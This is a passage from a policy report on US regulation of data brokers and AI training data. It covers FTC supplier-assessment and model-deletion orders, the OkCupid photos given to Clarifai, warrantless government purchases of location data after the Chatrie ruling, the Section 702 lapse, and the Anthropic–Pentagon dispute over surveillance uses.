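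One count of the Mobilewalla complaint treated the failure to verify consent as an unfair practice in its own right. Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, then the Commission's three Democratic members, defended this count in a joint statement. Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner, dissented, arguing that the majority had not adequately explained its case. If the majority was right, a buyer can break the law by failing to ask how its supplier got the data, even if the buyer has made no promises to anyone. Mobilewalla settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

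### What a broker must verify

The FTC addresses careless data buying by requiring companies to check their suppliers through a *supplier assessment program*. It included this requirement in its settlements with X-Mode Social (now Outlogic) and InMarket, both announced in January 2024, and later in those with Gravy and Mobilewalla.

The supplier assessment requirement in the FTC's *Decision and Order* for Gravy and Venntel is typical. The broker has 30 days to assess a new supplier and must repeat the assessment every year. Each assessment must be "designed to confirm that consumers provide Affirmative Express Consent if feasible". This means clear agreement after a separate notice of what data the company collects and why, so a line in a privacy policy does not count. If that is not feasible, Gravy must confirm that people specifically consented to the collection, use and disclosure of their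 location. It must also keep the suppliers' answers and stop using or selling any precise location data that lacks consent.

InMarket collects data through a software kit that other companies build into their apps, so its check covers those companies. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for InMarket also forbids it to sell or license location data, which rules out downstream buyers. The law firm Perkins Coie infers from the X-Mode and InMarket settlements that the FTC does not consider contract language sufficient. Mobilewalla's contracts required suppliers to obey the law, and its case is a good example of why such language is not enough.

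The check has two weaknesses. First, the FTC criticised Mobilewalla for looking at three to five apps, but Gravy's order sets no minimum number of apps that a broker must check. Second, the assessment covers the companies that have a data-sharing agreement with the broker, and those companies may have bought the data from someone else. Because the program must be "designed to ensure" consent, a conscientious broker would trace the data back to the app, but a less conscientious one could just send out a longer questionnaire and file the replies.

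### What a broker must do about its buyers

The FTC also found fault with what happened after the sale. It said X-Mode lacked adequate safeguards against misuse of its data downstream.

Gravy must therefore try to stop its buyers from using location data to find out where someone lives, or to link people to gay bars, protests and similar places. Its contracts must ban these uses and require buyers to impose the same ban on anyone to whom they resell the raw data. This flow-down clause was missing when the photo site sold Ana's picture. The FTC can seek fines if Gravy leaves it out. Gravy must also use "marking techniques, such as seeding or salting", which means planting records that expose a buyer if it resells the data in breach of its contract, much as Reddit did with its planted post.

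Gravy must assess every year whether each buyer still holding the data is complying, and it must drop any that are not. If it finds that someone has shared the data in breach of contract, it must report this to the FTC within 30 days.

The flow-down clause applies only to data in its "Raw Format", before any processing or analysis. A buyer that cleans the data and resells it, or sells a model trained on it, does not have to pass the ban on to its customers. The order bans particular uses of the data, and AI training as such is not one of them.

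The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights nonprofit, objected to a similar gap in the X-Mode settlement. X-Mode may not sell data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, but it may convert that data into something other than location data, such as an inference about the person. CDT pointed out that the order sets no limits on how the converted data is used. Gravy's order contains the same exception.

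### Whether the brokers have complied

Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether the supplier check has ever led a broker to turn a supplier away. The order against Gravy, which became final in January 2025 (FTC, 2025), required the company to confirm in writing that it had deleted its old data and to file a sworn compliance report a year later, in early 2026. The FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*, includes the complaint and the settlement papers but no compliance report. The FTC does not routinely publish such reports, so Gravy may well have filed one.

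Hackers also stole some of the data before the order took effect. In January 2025 Gravy's parent company, Unacast, disclosed that an intruder had taken files from Gravy's cloud storage, and samples of location data appeared online. Deleting Gravy's own copies does not remove the stolen ones.

### Kochava and the narrower order of 2026

Kochava, an Idaho data broker, fought the FTC for almost four years. The agency sued in August 2022 over the sale of location data from hundreds of millions of phones and amended its complaint twice, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026).

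In February 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. He held that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury under section 5. Kochava objected that none of the FTC's examples of harm involved its data, but he ruled that harm from similar data could show that injury was likely. That reasoning helps in any case about resold data, since a victim can rarely prove which broker's file a stalker or employer used.

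The parties settled on 4 May 2026. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) notes that the proposed order bans the sale of sensitive location data, with a narrow exception, and again requires a supplier assessment program. The supplier assessment requirement has therefore survived a change of administration.

The FTC's Kochava order lacks some protections that were in its earlier X-Mode order, according to *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, a Yale Journal on Regulation article by two former FTC officials and a former general counsel of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Kochava order's list of sensitive places leaves out prisons, union offices and services for immigrants. The X-Mode order forbade the company to sell sensitive location data or use it in its products, but the main ban in the Kochava order covers only sale and disclosure.

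For AI, the loss of the ban on use is probably the most important change. A ban on sale alone would not stop a broker from training a model on a list of people who visited a clinic and selling the model's predictions. The Kochava order drops the exception for converted data that CDT disliked, but a company that may use the data anyway has little need for that exception.

Each FTC order binds only the company that signed it. Senator Ron Wyden complained in 2024 that the FTC "should not have to play data broker whack-a-mole", The Record reported. California and a few other states make brokers register, but there is no national register. In December 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a general rule that would have treated many brokers as credit reporting agencies, which may sell reports only for purposes the law permits. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

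### Orders to destroy models

In December 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, to destroy algorithms, and it is usually cited as the first company to receive such an order. Its data came through Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who offered a personality quiz through a Facebook app in 2014. The app told users that it would not collect their names or other identifying details, but it collected their Facebook IDs. Roughly 250,000 people used the app, and through them Kogan obtained data on at least 50 million of their friends. He used the quiz answers to build an algorithm that predicted personality from Facebook "likes", and Kogan's company supplied the scores to Cambridge Analytica.

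The FTC could act against Cambridge Analytica, which had bought the data, because it accused the company of helping to deceive the quiz-takers. Kogan and Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, settled, and the company did not contest the case. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and anything that originated from it "in whole or in part", including algorithms and equations. By then the company had been insolvent for more than a year, so the order had little practical effect.

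The first real test of such an order was the case against Everalbum, which ran Ever, a photo-storage app. Everalbum told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default. The company trained face-recognition software partly on users' photos and sold the software to businesses. In 2021 it agreed to delete the models it had built with those photos. By then it had renamed itself Paravision, and it said its newest model used no Ever data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the deletion requirement as a change from earlier settlements, which had let companies keep algorithms built from wrongly obtained data.

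The FTC has since repeated the remedy in several kinds of case.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook data under false pretences | Algorithms and equations that originated from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Using face recognition on photos without the promised consent | Face-recognition models built with users' photos |
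| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collecting children's data without their parents' consent | Models and algorithms built with it |
| Ring, 2023 | Letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos | Models and algorithms derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using face recognition on shoppers without proper safeguards | Models and algorithms built with their images |
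| Avast, 2024 | Selling browsing data after promising privacy | Algorithms that its subsidiary Jumpshot derived from it |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Selling sensitive location data without informed consent | Models and derived data |
| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Selling sensitive location data without verifying consent | Models, algorithms and derived data |

In nearly all these cases, the company at fault also held the models, so the FTC did not have to follow the data to anyone else. Where it tried to, it mostly had the company notify the recipients. Gravy had to inform customers who had received the data in the previous three years that the FTC required its deletion. Mobilewalla had to instruct its customers to delete the data, and Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete images and anything built with them, but none of the recipients in these three cases had signed the orders.

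The model clauses also have exceptions that let Gravy keep its old data and models if, within 90 days, it made the data anonymous or non-sensitive, or obtained records showing that people had consented. The FTC describes similar exceptions in the proposed X-Mode settlement. Gravy's order defines a *data product* to include only models "in Respondents' custody or control", so a customer that had trained a model on Gravy's data could keep the model.

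### Three million OkCupid photos

The clearest example of personal data reaching a separate company's models involves the dating site OkCupid and the AI company Clarifai. Most of the details come from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, and OkCupid's owner neither admitted nor denied them.

In September 2014 Clarifai's chief executive, Matthew Zeiler, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for large sets of users' photos. Zeiler wrote that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The two companies had no business relationship, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with users' demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved.

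OkCupid gave Clarifai the photos for free, without a signed agreement or any limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy said it shared personal information only with service providers, business partners and related companies, when the law required it, or after giving users a chance to opt out. Clarifai was not a service provider, business partner or related company, the law did not require the sharing, and users had no chance to opt out.

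Three million photos was a lot for the time. Facebook trained DeepFace, a leading face-recognition system of 2014, on about 4.4 million images.

OkCupid's users learned about the sharing from the press. When *The New York Times* was preparing an article about the photos in 2019, OkCupid's executives drafted a statement that obscured what had happened. OkCupid told users who asked that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false. In 2020, the FTC demanded documents from Match, OkCupid's parent company. Match did not fully comply, and in May 2022 the agency asked a court to compel it to do so, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. The court sided with the FTC, which later accused the companies of trying to obstruct its investigation.

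OkCupid users had meanwhile tried to sue Clarifai under Illinois's biometric privacy act, which covers companies that merely receive people's face scans. The case failed before the court considered whether Clarifai had broken the act. Privacy World's *Following Court Win on BIPA Claims, FTC Ramps Up Investigation* (2022) reports that Clarifai had made only two sales in Illinois, worth seven cents, which was too little to give an Illinois court jurisdiction over it. A state law that covers recipients is therefore of limited use against a company in another state.

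The FTC filed its complaint and the settlement together on 30 March 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its sister company Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how the dating service handles personal data, and requires them to keep records and file reports. The order lasts 20 years and covers only OkCupid and any successor, not the rest of Match's roughly 45 dating platforms. It imposes no fine and requires no deletion, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

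### What Clarifai has said it deleted

Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, according to a document seen by Reuters. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone else. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should not have settled for less in the first place. An FTC spokesman called the issue "completely baseless" and accused Democrats of inventing it.

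Clarifai says it also deleted the models, although no order required it to. Nobody outside the company appears to have verified this. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. It has not publicly explained how it identified the models, whether it searched backups and copies of the face data it had extracted from the photos, or whether customers still have versions of the software. It also has not said what happened to any later models it may have built using the deleted ones.

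The two statements also differ in how the law treats them. The certification to the FTC concerned the data, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. The claim about the models went to the office of a member of Congress, and the same criminal law covers statements to Congress more narrowly.

The Cambridge Analytica case is a reason for caution about unaudited deletion certificates. Facebook learned in 2015 that Kogan had transferred user data to Cambridge Analytica, and both assured Facebook that they had deleted it, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. Clarifai has more to lose from a false statement, since it has worked for the US military and has well-known investors, including Nvidia. It also had years to prepare, so an inspector who arrived now might find little to check.

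### Why the FTC sued OkCupid and left Clarifai alone

To prove deception, the FTC needed only to compare OkCupid's privacy policy with its transfer of data to Clarifai. "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make," its consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, said when the FTC announced the case. Clarifai had made no promise to OkCupid's users, and a recipient that makes no promises has none to break. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes the case as a return to this simpler kind of deception claim.

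The FTC would have had to accuse Clarifai of unfairness instead. It could have used the theory it had applied to Mobilewalla, which it charged with failing to verify consent. Clarifai arguably did worse than Mobilewalla, since it asked its own investors for the photos and received them with no paperwork. The ruling in *Kochava* that lost privacy can be an injury would also have helped. But the FTC would have had to show that Clarifai's own conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, and to defend a theory that had divided its commissioners and that no court had approved.

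The age of the case was another obstacle. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, under which the agency sued OkCupid, applies to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, where Clarifai is based, held that a violation in the distant past is not enough. OkCupid's years of denials gave the FTC more recent conduct to sue over. As with the brokers, the agency could still have used its in-house procedure against Clarifai, which also covers past conduct.

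The FTC could not obtain money from either company. The Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that section 13(b) does not let the agency recover money for consumers. The agency can seek fines when a company breaks an existing order or certain rules, such as those on children's data, but not for a first breach of section 5 like OkCupid's.

The FTC could have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the photos and models, as it had required Rite Aid and Mobilewalla to ask the recipients of their data. That would at least have put the request in a public order. But OkCupid had never made Clarifai sign anything, so it would have had no contract to enforce if Clarifai refused.

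### The arguments over model deletion

Supporters of model deletion argue that it deters violations. A company that has to delete only the data keeps most of the benefit, because its model has already learned from that data. Since the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender under section 5, losing the model may be the only serious penalty. That risk also gives a developer a reason to question its suppliers closely before it trains.

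Deleting a model is a weaker deterrent the later it happens. Clarifai had the photos for over eleven years, and face recognition improved greatly in that time, so any model it trained on them in 2014 had probably lost most of its commercial value long before April 2026. Everalbum, too, had a replacement ready. A developer could reasonably conclude that it can use the data first and delete the model when it is obsolete. Routinely publishing how long the models were in use would make this easier to judge, but Clarifai has not disclosed that information.

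Opponents argue that deletion is out of proportion to the wrong. Orders usually cover any model built "in whole or in part" with the data, so one bad file among billions could force a company to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers who rely on the model would also lose it, though they had nothing to do with the data. The company could instead retrain without the file, but for a large language model that may cost nearly as much as the original training. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" particular items are cheaper, but it is hard to prove that they worked.

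This objection is strong for a general-purpose model but weak for the models in the FTC's cases. Ever promised its users control over face recognition but used their photos to build face recognition software. The photos contributed much to the software's performance, and the software did what the users had not agreed to. Deleting it is closer to returning stolen goods than to a punishment. Three million dating photos would be a tiny share of a chatbot's training data, and money would be the better remedy. Unfortunately, the FTC generally cannot seek money in such a case, so it must choose between an excessive remedy and almost none.

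The agency's power to order deletion is also less certain than it may appear from the table. Every company listed either settled or, like Cambridge Analytica, did not defend itself. A large developer with a valuable model would have strong reason to appeal, and the courts would then have to decide whether section 5 allows such orders.

An order that survived an appeal would still have to define which models it covers. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on the OkCupid photos, uses it to label ten million other pictures, and then trains a second model only on those pictures and labels. The second model's training data would contain no OkCupid photos, but its labels would come from a model trained on them.

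The Cambridge Analytica wording covers anything that originated in part from the data, so it probably includes the second model. Gravy's wording is less clear. It covers "derived data", including inferences, so an equivalent order would require the company to destroy the labels. But it covers models only if the company developed them using the original data, and the company could argue that it developed the second model using the labels. Clarifai told Trahan's office that it had deleted models, which the office described as "trained on the data". Read literally, that description would not include the second model.

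Whichever wording the FTC chose, it would need records of how the company built each model. Only the company would have those records, and an investigator who starts five or ten years later may find that it did not keep them.

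## Government purchases of data and the third-party doctrine

Venntel, the Gravy Analytics subsidiary in the FTC's case, sold phone location data to government agencies. Police need a warrant, meaning a judge's permission based on probable cause to suspect a crime, to get the same kind of record from Google or a phone company. No court has directly decided whether police need a warrant to buy the record from a broker.

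The warrant rule comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. It restricts what the government may collect and does not address AI training. But judges and legislators have argued for years about whether it applies when the government buys data instead of demanding it. The same kind of gap between taking data and buying it lets a developer buy a file it could not lawfully have scraped.

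### How sharing a record can remove its protection

The Fourth Amendment applies only when the government conducts a "search", which usually means intruding where a person reasonably expects privacy. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents subpoenaed a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that this did not intrude on his privacy, because he had shown his finances to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass the information on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a phone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Court held that he could not expect those numbers to stay private, since he knew the company handled them.

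Under the *third-party doctrine*, people who voluntarily give information to a company lose Fourth Amendment protection for it, even if they expected the company to keep it confidential. In the 1970s this covered a fairly narrow set of records, but a modern phone gives companies a continuous record of where its owner goes and what they read.

The Court first limited how the doctrine applies to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had used a court order, which is easier to get than a warrant, to obtain 127 days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the FBI needed a warrant. It reasoned that the records were far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers, and that people do not really choose to share them because it is hard to live without a phone. Chief Justice John Roberts called the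 decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not address collection for national security.

### The Chatrie decision

*Carpenter* involved months of records about one suspect, whereas in *Chatrie* the police began without a suspect and obtained about two hours of records. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, officers obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. Google gave them anonymised data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The officers narrowed the list in two stages, then obtained the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

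In *United States v. Okello Chatrie* (2024), a Fourth Circuit panel held that the police had not carried out a search, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with Google. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. According to the official summary of *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres, and so revealed more than the phone mast records in *Carpenter*. Many users treated it as a private journal. The short period covered by the data made no difference, since even a brief record can show a visit to a doctor or a political meeting.

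The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. The Court answered that Google had repeatedly pressed users to do so, often warning that their devices would not work correctly otherwise. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her opinion that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

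The ruling did not free Chatrie. Jake Laperruque and Katelyn Ringrose explain in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (2026) that the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this particular warrant was reasonable. By the time of the decision, Google had stopped keeping the data in a form that police could search this way. According to the magazine Criminal Legal News, police have since turned to other ways of finding unknown people by location, and federal agencies now buy advertising data to do much the same thing without a warrant.

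### What agencies have bought

Much of what is known about these purchases comes from journalists and from Senator Ron Wyden's letters to the agencies. In 2020, Vice reported that the US military was buying location data collected by ordinary apps, including a Muslim prayer app. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it bought phone location data that included Americans, and that its staff had received permission to search the Americans' data five times in two and a half years. In December 2023, the National Security Agency told him that it bought records showing which computers inside the United States communicated over the internet, but not what they sent. It said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country.

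The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and CDT cite these letters and reports in a 2026 court filing, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*. They also cite a 2025 report by 404 Media, a technology news site, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to buy a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones a day. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising industry. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record, a supporter of a ban cited reports that the Department of Homeland Security had used purchased data to track protesters in real time.

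The practice is well documented, but outsiders know little about individual uses. Unlike a warrant, a purchase does not leave a court record that a defendant can challenge. People whose location data an agency bought will usually never learn of it unless the data turns up in a prosecution, and it may not turn up there if investigators used it only as a lead and gathered their evidence another way. Some of this may change in California, where registered brokers must now disclose sales to the federal government.

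### Why agencies think they need no warrant

The agencies mainly argue that buying data from a willing broker, as any other customer would, differs from demanding it. The DIA told Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data for intelligence purposes. In a December 2023 letter, the Defense Department said it knew of no law or court ruling requiring a court order to obtain information that is equally available to foreign adversaries, companies and private citizens. Under the department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities, data is publicly available if the public can get it by subscription or purchase.

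The Stored Communications Act of 1986 leaves a similar gap. It bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without a legal order, but it lets them give records other than the contents of messages to anyone else. A broker that receives those records is usually outside the act and can sell them to an agency. Other rules limit what phone companies may sell, but many apps and advertising firms were never covered.

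*Chatrie* weakens the agencies' position but does not settle the matter. If phone users have not really shared their location with Google, it is hard to see how they have shared it with a broker they have never heard of. According to the Court's official summary, the police carried out a search when they "acquired" the data, and buying is a way of acquiring. But a warrant had compelled Google to hand over the data, and the Court was not asked about a willing seller. Criminal Legal News points out that neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* decided the question of purchases. Intelligence agencies can add that *Carpenter* did not address national security collection.

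The agencies' best remaining argument is that anyone can buy the data, and people can hardly expect privacy in something on open sale. But the people the data describes did not put it on sale, and most do not know that anyone did. The argument also makes a constitutional protection depend on the data market, so people have less protection from the government as brokers sell more.

### The intelligence community's own report

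In January 2022, a panel of senior advisers to the Director of National Intelligence finished a report on commercially available information, which the government declassified in June 2023. The panel confirmed that intelligence agencies were buying a great deal of this information and said it had clear intelligence value. It also found that the data covered nearly everyone, and that agencies could once have obtained such data, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a stated reason.

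The panel warned that buyers could often work out whose records they held even after a seller had removed the names. For example, they could use the movements of people's phones to identify who had attended a protest. In the panel's view, the government could never have ordered everyone to carry a tracking device and log their reading and friendships, but phones and web tracking had produced much the same information without any order. It advised the agencies to catalogue what they were buying and to set stricter rules for sensitive data. The advice to catalogue purchases suggests that the agencies did not have a full list of them, just as many AI developers have no full list of what their suppliers sold them.

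In 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a policy framework directing agencies to document and protect sensitive purchased data. The framework does not require agencies to get a warrant. Because it is an internal policy, a later director can change it, and people whose data the agencies buy cannot enforce it in court.

### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

The *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records about Americans that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Records bought in violation of the ban would be inadmissible in court. The 2024 version also addressed cases where another part of government buys the records and passes them on to these agencies.

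Supporters of the ban argue that a constitutional protection should not depend on whether an agency pays. According to Criminal Legal News, buying data makes access depend on an agency's budget rather than on probable cause. Supporters also point out that an agency with good grounds could still ask a judge for access to the data. Some object that judges are too slow in an emergency, but sponsors of a related bill responded in the Senate that they had included an exception for emergencies.

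The Biden administration strongly opposed the bill in 2024, saying that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data, so Americans would gain no privacy while their government lost a source of intelligence. This objection fairly describes the bill's limits, but it also supports restricting sales to all buyers. The administration overlooked the main reason for the Fourth Amendment, which is that a government, unlike a retailer, can arrest and prosecute people.

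A more difficult objection concerns investigations that do not yet have a suspect. Investigators use bulk data to find leads, often before they have the evidence a warrant requires. Without that evidence, the bill would prevent the search, though its supporters tend to describe the effect as a delay. Whether this is a drawback or the purpose of the bill depends on one's view of police searching many innocent people's movements to find one guilty person. A warrant rule need not end such searches, since the police in *Chatrie* got a warrant before they had a suspect. But the courts have yet to say when such a warrant is reasonable.

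The House of Representatives passed the bill 219 to 199 on 17 April 2024, with support from both parties, according to Bastion Daily (2026). The Senate did not take it up. Congressional leaders also removed a similar ban from a defence bill that year, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*.

### The 2026 fight over Section 702

In 2026 supporters tried to attach the ban to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which was due to expire in April and which the intelligence agencies badly wanted to keep. Section 702 lets agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. This also gives the agencies Americans' messages to those foreigners, and the FBI and other agencies can search the collection for Americans' communications without a warrant.

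Two bipartisan Senate bills would have renewed Section 702 with restrictions. Senator Ron Wyden's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would have extended it for four years and included the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act as its second title. The SAFE Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Mike Lee, would also have stopped the government from buying personal data from brokers without a warrant. According to the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the reformers were united by the aims of ending warrantless searches of Americans' messages and warrantless purchases of their data.

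The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, which opposed the reforms, called both bills repackaged versions of proposals that had failed in the previous renewal and argued that Wyden's would harm Section 702. Its objection is mainly about searches of intercepted messages. It has less force against a ban on data purchases, because the House passed one in 2024.

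Congress could not agree to renew or reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It extended the deadline by ten days, and on 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year extension without a warrant requirement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The Senate declined to take up the bill, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that both chambers then agreed to another 45 days. In early June, seven Republican senators joined nearly all the Democrats to block a further extension, according to Common Dreams (2026). The House rejected an extension on 11 June, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

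Surveillance under Section 702 continued anyway. A special court had approved a year's collection in March, and EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains that this approval outlasts the statute. The approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Matt Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In November, supporters of the power, including senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, pushed to restore it before the newly elected Congress took office. They wanted to use the annual defence bill, according to James Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026).

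More than 25 civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose that plan. They again asked for an end to the purchases, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

The lapse did not limit purchases, because agencies do not rely on Section 702 to buy data. Reformers could hold up a surveillance law by refusing to vote for it, but agencies' ability to buy data has no expiry date, so purchases continue when Congress fails to agree.

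### Montana's ban

Montana went further than Congress in 2025, becoming the first state to bar its own government agencies, including the police, from buying sensitive personal data that they would otherwise need legal authority to obtain. The law, SB 282, covers data such as precise location, the contents of electronic communications and financial records. Agencies can still get the data with a warrant, a court-approved investigative subpoena or the person's consent.

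Montana's law applies to what an agency does, no matter how many brokers handled the data first. But it binds only state and local bodies, so the FBI or a private company can still buy the location history of someone in Billings. Montana also has few agencies with budgets for bulk data, so it offers only a limited test of how much a ban would hinder investigators.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and bulk data on Americans

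AI makes purchased data more useful because a model can search and connect records that analysts would not have time to read. This capability was one cause of a public dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War). The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In January 2026 it asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

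Purchased data became a sticking point in the last hours of the talks. People briefed on the talks said that Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, wanted to be able to collect and analyse unclassified commercial data on Americans in bulk, such as location and web browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but wanted a binding promise that the department would not use Claude on the commercial data. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* describes earlier drafts in which the department softened its commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate".

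Anthropic asked for a contract term limiting the use of purchased data because the law had no equivalent. Intercepted messages are more intimate than advertising data, but a court supervises their collection under FISA, and Congress has set rules for it. Almost nothing limits what an agency may do with data it has bought.

The department's public statements were compatible with its request. A spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But if analysing purchased data is lawful, the department may not count it as surveillance, and a promise to act lawfully would still allow the analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "surveillance".

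Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the department's terms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department cancelled its contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's missed deadline, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company also opposed mass surveillance of Americans. After criticism, he said the contract would expressly cover monitoring Americans through commercially acquired personal data.

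Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction in March, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that Hegseth had acted within his authority, and one of the three judges dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Samuel Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court will probably agree to do so. The case is about whether the government may blacklist a supplier, so even a win for Anthropic would not affect the purchases.

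A supplier's refusal is also a fragile restriction, because it binds only a customer that signs, and only while that customer needs the supplier. The department had another supplier within hours. People who think elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools can also object that a private company should not write surveillance policy, though their objection is weaker because Congress has not written one.

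### Analysis and training

There is little evidence that agencies use purchased data to train models. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, Annie Bang and Ryan Gallagher describe agencies buying browsing histories and location data and using AI to analyse them at scale, but this is use of a trained model, not training. The ACLU and CDT cite reports of government software that scans social media, scores travellers for risk and picks out targets for immigration enforcement. Someone must have trained the models behind some of these tools, but the reports mostly describe what the tools do.

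An enforcer's options after a breach depend on whether the agency only analysed the purchased records or also trained a model on them. If it only analysed them, it could delete them without changing the model it used, as Perplexity could with its stored Reddit posts. A model trained on the records would raise the same problems as Clarifai's face-recognition models, and security classification would make it even harder to inspect.

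### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Government purchases resemble data laundering in that both can bypass a restriction that covers only one way of getting the data. The Stored Communications Act stops a phone company from volunteering records to the police, but it doesn't stop a broker from selling them. Section 1201 may similarly fail to cover a developer that buys scraped results as a file. Montana's law and the Illinois biometric act avoid this weakness because they cover buying as well as collecting.

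The comparison fails because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and people acting as its agents, not private companies. A broker that collects phone locations without consent has not violated it, and neither has a developer that trains on them. Even if the Supreme Court required agencies to get a warrant before buying location data, AI developers could still buy it, subject to FTC and state requirements.

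The Fourth Amendment also binds the agency at the end of the chain, whereas Ana's contract term bound only the aggregator near the beginning. An agency cannot claim that it did not know about the amendment, and a court does not need to trace the data back through several sellers to establish that the agency is bound. The court only has to decide whether the purchase counts as a search. AI developers are much harder to cover in this way because there are many of them, in many countries.

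## California's disclosure and deletion laws

California allows AI developers to buy personal data from brokers but requires disclosures from both. Brokers must report each year whether they sold data to a developer of generative AI, and developers must publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, brokers must also delete the records of any Californian who files a single request with the state.

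### What brokers must report

The Delete Act of 2023 requires every business that acted as a data broker in the previous year to register each January with the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which publishes the registry.

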